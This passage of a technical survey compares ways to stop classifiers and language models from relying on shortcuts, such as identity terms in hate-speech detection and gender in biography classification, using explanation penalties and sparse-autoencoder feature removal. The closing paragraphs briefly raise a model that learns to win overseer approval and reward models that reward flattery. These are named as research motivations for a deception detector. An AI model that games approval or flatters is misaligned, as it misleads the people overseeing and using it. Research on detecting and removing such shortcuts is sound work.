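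The weighting method is also a poor proxy for rebalancing. It gives more weight to toxic and harmless comments alike, so if 30% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic before, toxic ones still carry 30% of the weight afterwards. Dixon and colleagues had earlier weakened the correlation by adding text from Wikipedia articles until sentences with identity terms were toxic no more often than average. Liu and Avci say this remedy was only partly successful and reduced accuracy, but they did not include it in their comparison.

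A drawback of the penalty is that the network also ignores an identity term when someone uses it as an insult. Training with the penalty took 30 minutes instead of one, or 6 minutes with a coarser calculation of the attributions.

### Hate speech and news articles

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, used BERT, a pretrained language model, and penalised a different kind of explanation. Their method, sampling and occlusion (SOC), hides a word w and measures how much the score for "hate" changes. It averages this change over plausible substitutes for the neighbouring words:

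φ(w) = average of [ s(text) − s(text without w) ]

The penalty is α × Σ φ(w)², summed over the group identifiers in the text. Hiding a word is a large change to the input, so a network can't make this penalty small just by having a flat gradient. Because SOC averages over different neighbouring words, the penalty targets the word's own effect, and the network can still use the word in combination with others.

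The training set had 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. The researchers chose 25 group identifiers from the words that most influenced a simple linear classifier. To count false alarms, they collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained these words and assumed that none was hate speech. The table gives percentages averaged over ten runs.

| Training | F1 on Gab | Accuracy on news articles |
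|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.9 | 77.8 |
| Identifiers deleted from all texts | 63.4 | 89.8 |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 83.2 |
| SOC penalty, α = 1 | 66.7 | 90.1 |

With α = 1, the penalty avoided false alarms as well as deletion did, and it caught 69.4% of the hateful posts, compared with 60.1% for deletion. Deleting the identifiers removes useful evidence, because whether a post is hateful can depend on whom it is about. There was less room for improvement on sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. Accuracy on the news articles rose from 92.3% to 95.4%, and F1 stayed at about 55%. Kennedy and colleagues did not test balanced training data.

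A similar penalty can make the bias worse. In *ER-Test*, Joshi and colleagues trained classifiers on the Stormfront sentences with a penalty on input times gradient, using five measures of disagreement with a list of group identifiers. Four of the five increased the differences in false-positive rates between identifiers, on Stormfront and on two unfamiliar datasets. Only the order loss reduced them, from 1.11 to 0.56 on Stormfront.

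One possible reason is that the researchers marked every word outside the list as important. Most of the measures would then push even words like "the" towards high scores, while the order loss only requires them to score higher than the identifiers. Kennedy and colleagues had penalised only the identifiers.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar text

The main experiments in *ER-Test* did not target a particular shortcut. Joshi and colleagues trained BigBird-Base, a language model for long texts, on short reviews of films and tested it on reviews from other sources. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs, for penalties that use the absolute difference between the model's word scores and the human marks.

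| Training | Same source | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 |
| Input × gradient, words marked in each review | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 |
| Input × gradient, general word list | 94.5 | 92.0 | 94.1 | 95.8 |
| Attention, words marked in each review | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 |

The penalties made no difference on familiar reviews but helped on unfamiliar ones. The largest gain, on long film reviews, is the least certain because the standard models' accuracy there had a standard deviation of 6.8 points. A general list of about 170,000 words and phrases with known sentiment worked about as well as marking each review by hand.

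For models judging whether one sentence follows from another, the best penalty raised F1 on an unfamiliar dataset from 46.2% to 55.3%. The researchers also counted how often a model labelled a sentence pair and all its edited versions correctly. This share was 16.8% with standard training and 16.2% with the same penalty. But on edited film reviews, it rose from 73.9% to 81.5% with the input-times-gradient penalty in the table.

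It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the marked words, because the study has no control with random or shuffled marks and more marks did not reliably help. Accuracy on long film reviews was 92.4% when a random 5% of the training reviews had marks, 86.2% with 15% and 89.8% with 50%. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, agreement with human marks did not predict accuracy on new reviews.

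*ER-Test* also compares marking words with collecting more data. Starting from 1,000 labelled reviews, the researchers estimated what paid annotators could add in a given time. Labelling a new review took 141 seconds on average, and marking the words in an already labelled one took 110. Marking 16 reviews (half an hour of work) helped the model on unfamiliar reviews about as much as labelling 615 new ones (24 hours).

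Labelling for 48 hours helped more than marking for 48 hours. The model handled 71.8% of edited film reviews consistently at the start, 73.4% with marking and 77.1% with labelling. The labelled reviews were ordinary ones, not chosen to break a shortcut. Counterfactual reviews written by people would be a stronger alternative to marking, although Joshi and He found that incomplete edits can make valid features look spurious.

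### Removing features inside the model

All these penalties need a shortcut that people can point to in the text. A shortcut such as a flattering tone has no fixed list of words. Sparse autoencoders offer another kind of explanation. They are small networks that rewrite a language model's internal activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x = Σ f_i(x) v_i + b + ε(x)

Each v_i is a fixed direction, called a feature, and f_i(x) is the strength of that feature for this text. Most features have a strength of zero. The constant b is the same for every text, and ε(x) is what the dictionary doesn't capture. A feature resembles a concept vector, but nobody has to choose the concept beforehand. People work out what a feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

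Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used such features to correct a classifier that tells nurses from professors by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. Their method, SHIFT, works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier on the activations of a language model. They used Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters.
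2. Estimate how much the classifier's loss would change if each feature were zero, and keep the features with the largest effects. This left 67.
3. Have a person inspect each of these features and judge whether it is relevant to the task. The researchers judged 55 irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated language.
4. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
5. Optionally, train the corrected classifier further on the same biased data.

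In SHIFT, a person uses the explanation to decide what to remove, rather than adding an explanation penalty to the loss. This makes the method more like P-ClArC than RRR. The table shows results on balanced biographies, in per cent. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answers matched the subject's gender; a classifier that ignored gender would score 50%.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
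|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on biased data | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT with further training matched the classifier trained on balanced data in overall accuracy and came within three points of it on the worst group. The training data contained no male nurses or female professors, so reweighting and subsampling could not have helped. Individual neurons worked poorly in place of the features because hardly any had a meaning that a person could judge.

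Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove shortcuts that nobody has identified in advance. Their experiment only partly tests this, because they built the biased dataset and judged the features themselves. Someone who did not suspect that gender was the shortcut might have judged some features differently.

### Deleting the words instead

The biography task may also be too easy. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports a much simpler correction, which was to delete pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mrs" from the biased biographies and train a linear classifier on the remaining text. The classifier's accuracy was 93.7% overall and 89.2% for the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with further training.

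That classifier used activations from the model's first layer. Deletion reached only 86.5% with activations from layer 4, which Marks and colleagues had used for their classifier, so the tie depends on the choice of layer.

The post's results also show that much of SHIFT's improvement on this task came from suppressing particular words. Ten of the 55 removed features belonged to the embedding layer, which represents each word before the model combines it with its neighbours. Removing only those ten gave a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, compared with 58.5% for removing only the other 45.

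Deletion requires someone who knows the shortcut and can list its words. SHIFT can reveal an unsuspected shortcut, and in principle it can remove one that no word list would capture. The biography task can't show the second advantage, because a short word list was enough.

### Blocking a concept during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, intervenes earlier, by blocking chosen directions while a language model trains on a new task. It leaves the training data unchanged. It uses the same operation as P-ClArC, except that it sets the activation along the direction to zero instead of to an average. Later layers never receive that part of the activation, so they can't learn to fit the labels with it. The last step of SHIFT relies on the same principle. With the gender features removed, further training on fully biased data raised worst-group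 accuracy from 76.0% to 89.0%.

The method can only block directions that someone has chosen. If the layers below the block are also being trained, a language model might learn to represent the concept along a new direction, as Fel and colleagues' image network did with the background. The Alignment Forum post lists Casademunt and colleagues' work among several follow-ups to SHIFT that found promising results on more complex datasets. It describes the settings of these follow-ups as fairly toy.

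### Larger models and automatic judges

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated SHIFT and applied it to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, as well as to Pythia-70M. They added a second dataset, Amazon reviews with labels for product category and rating. Their score shows how much of the gap to an unbiased classifier the removal closes:

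score = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

For the original SHIFT experiment, before further training, this gives (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced people in judging the features. Its agreement with human judgements, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, and it tended to miss features related to a concept. A faster version uses no judge. It trains a second classifier to predict the shortcut, then removes the features that matter most to that classifier. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, adopted this version. Because it needs shortcut labels, it can't find a shortcut that nobody has noticed.

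Automated removal was far from complete on the larger model. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the *SAEBench* test five times on a widely used autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B. The average score was 0.17 after removing 10 features and 0.35 after removing 500. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 0.86 from Pythia-70M, where people chose the features from many places in the model, but they show that success on a very small model doesn't guarantee similar success on a larger one.

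Chanin also found that the score often fell as an autoencoder trained, especially with 500 features removed, whereas Karvonen and colleagues had reported that it rose on average. On artificial data with known true features, better autoencoders scored lower when many features were removed. Chanin concludes that researchers should stop using the test to compare autoencoders. *Aligned Training* (2026), which appeared the same month, used the test on Gemma 2 2B and a Pythia model with 160 million parameters.

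Most of the evidence on language models comes from old or small ones. The studies of penalties on words tested a small convolutional network, BERT and BigBird, all from 2020 or earlier, and the largest model in the SHIFT experiments had two billion parameters. None of these studies compared an explanation penalty with training on properly rebalanced data.

The shortcuts were also simple. Marks and colleagues had a harder case in mind, in which a model learns from human feedback and "overseer approval" predicts the reward as well as good behaviour does. A similar problem arises in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training and may reward flattery along with correctness. According to the Alignment Forum post, no known study had tried to separate flattery from correctness. The post suggested building a better deception detector as a more convincing test of SHIFT.
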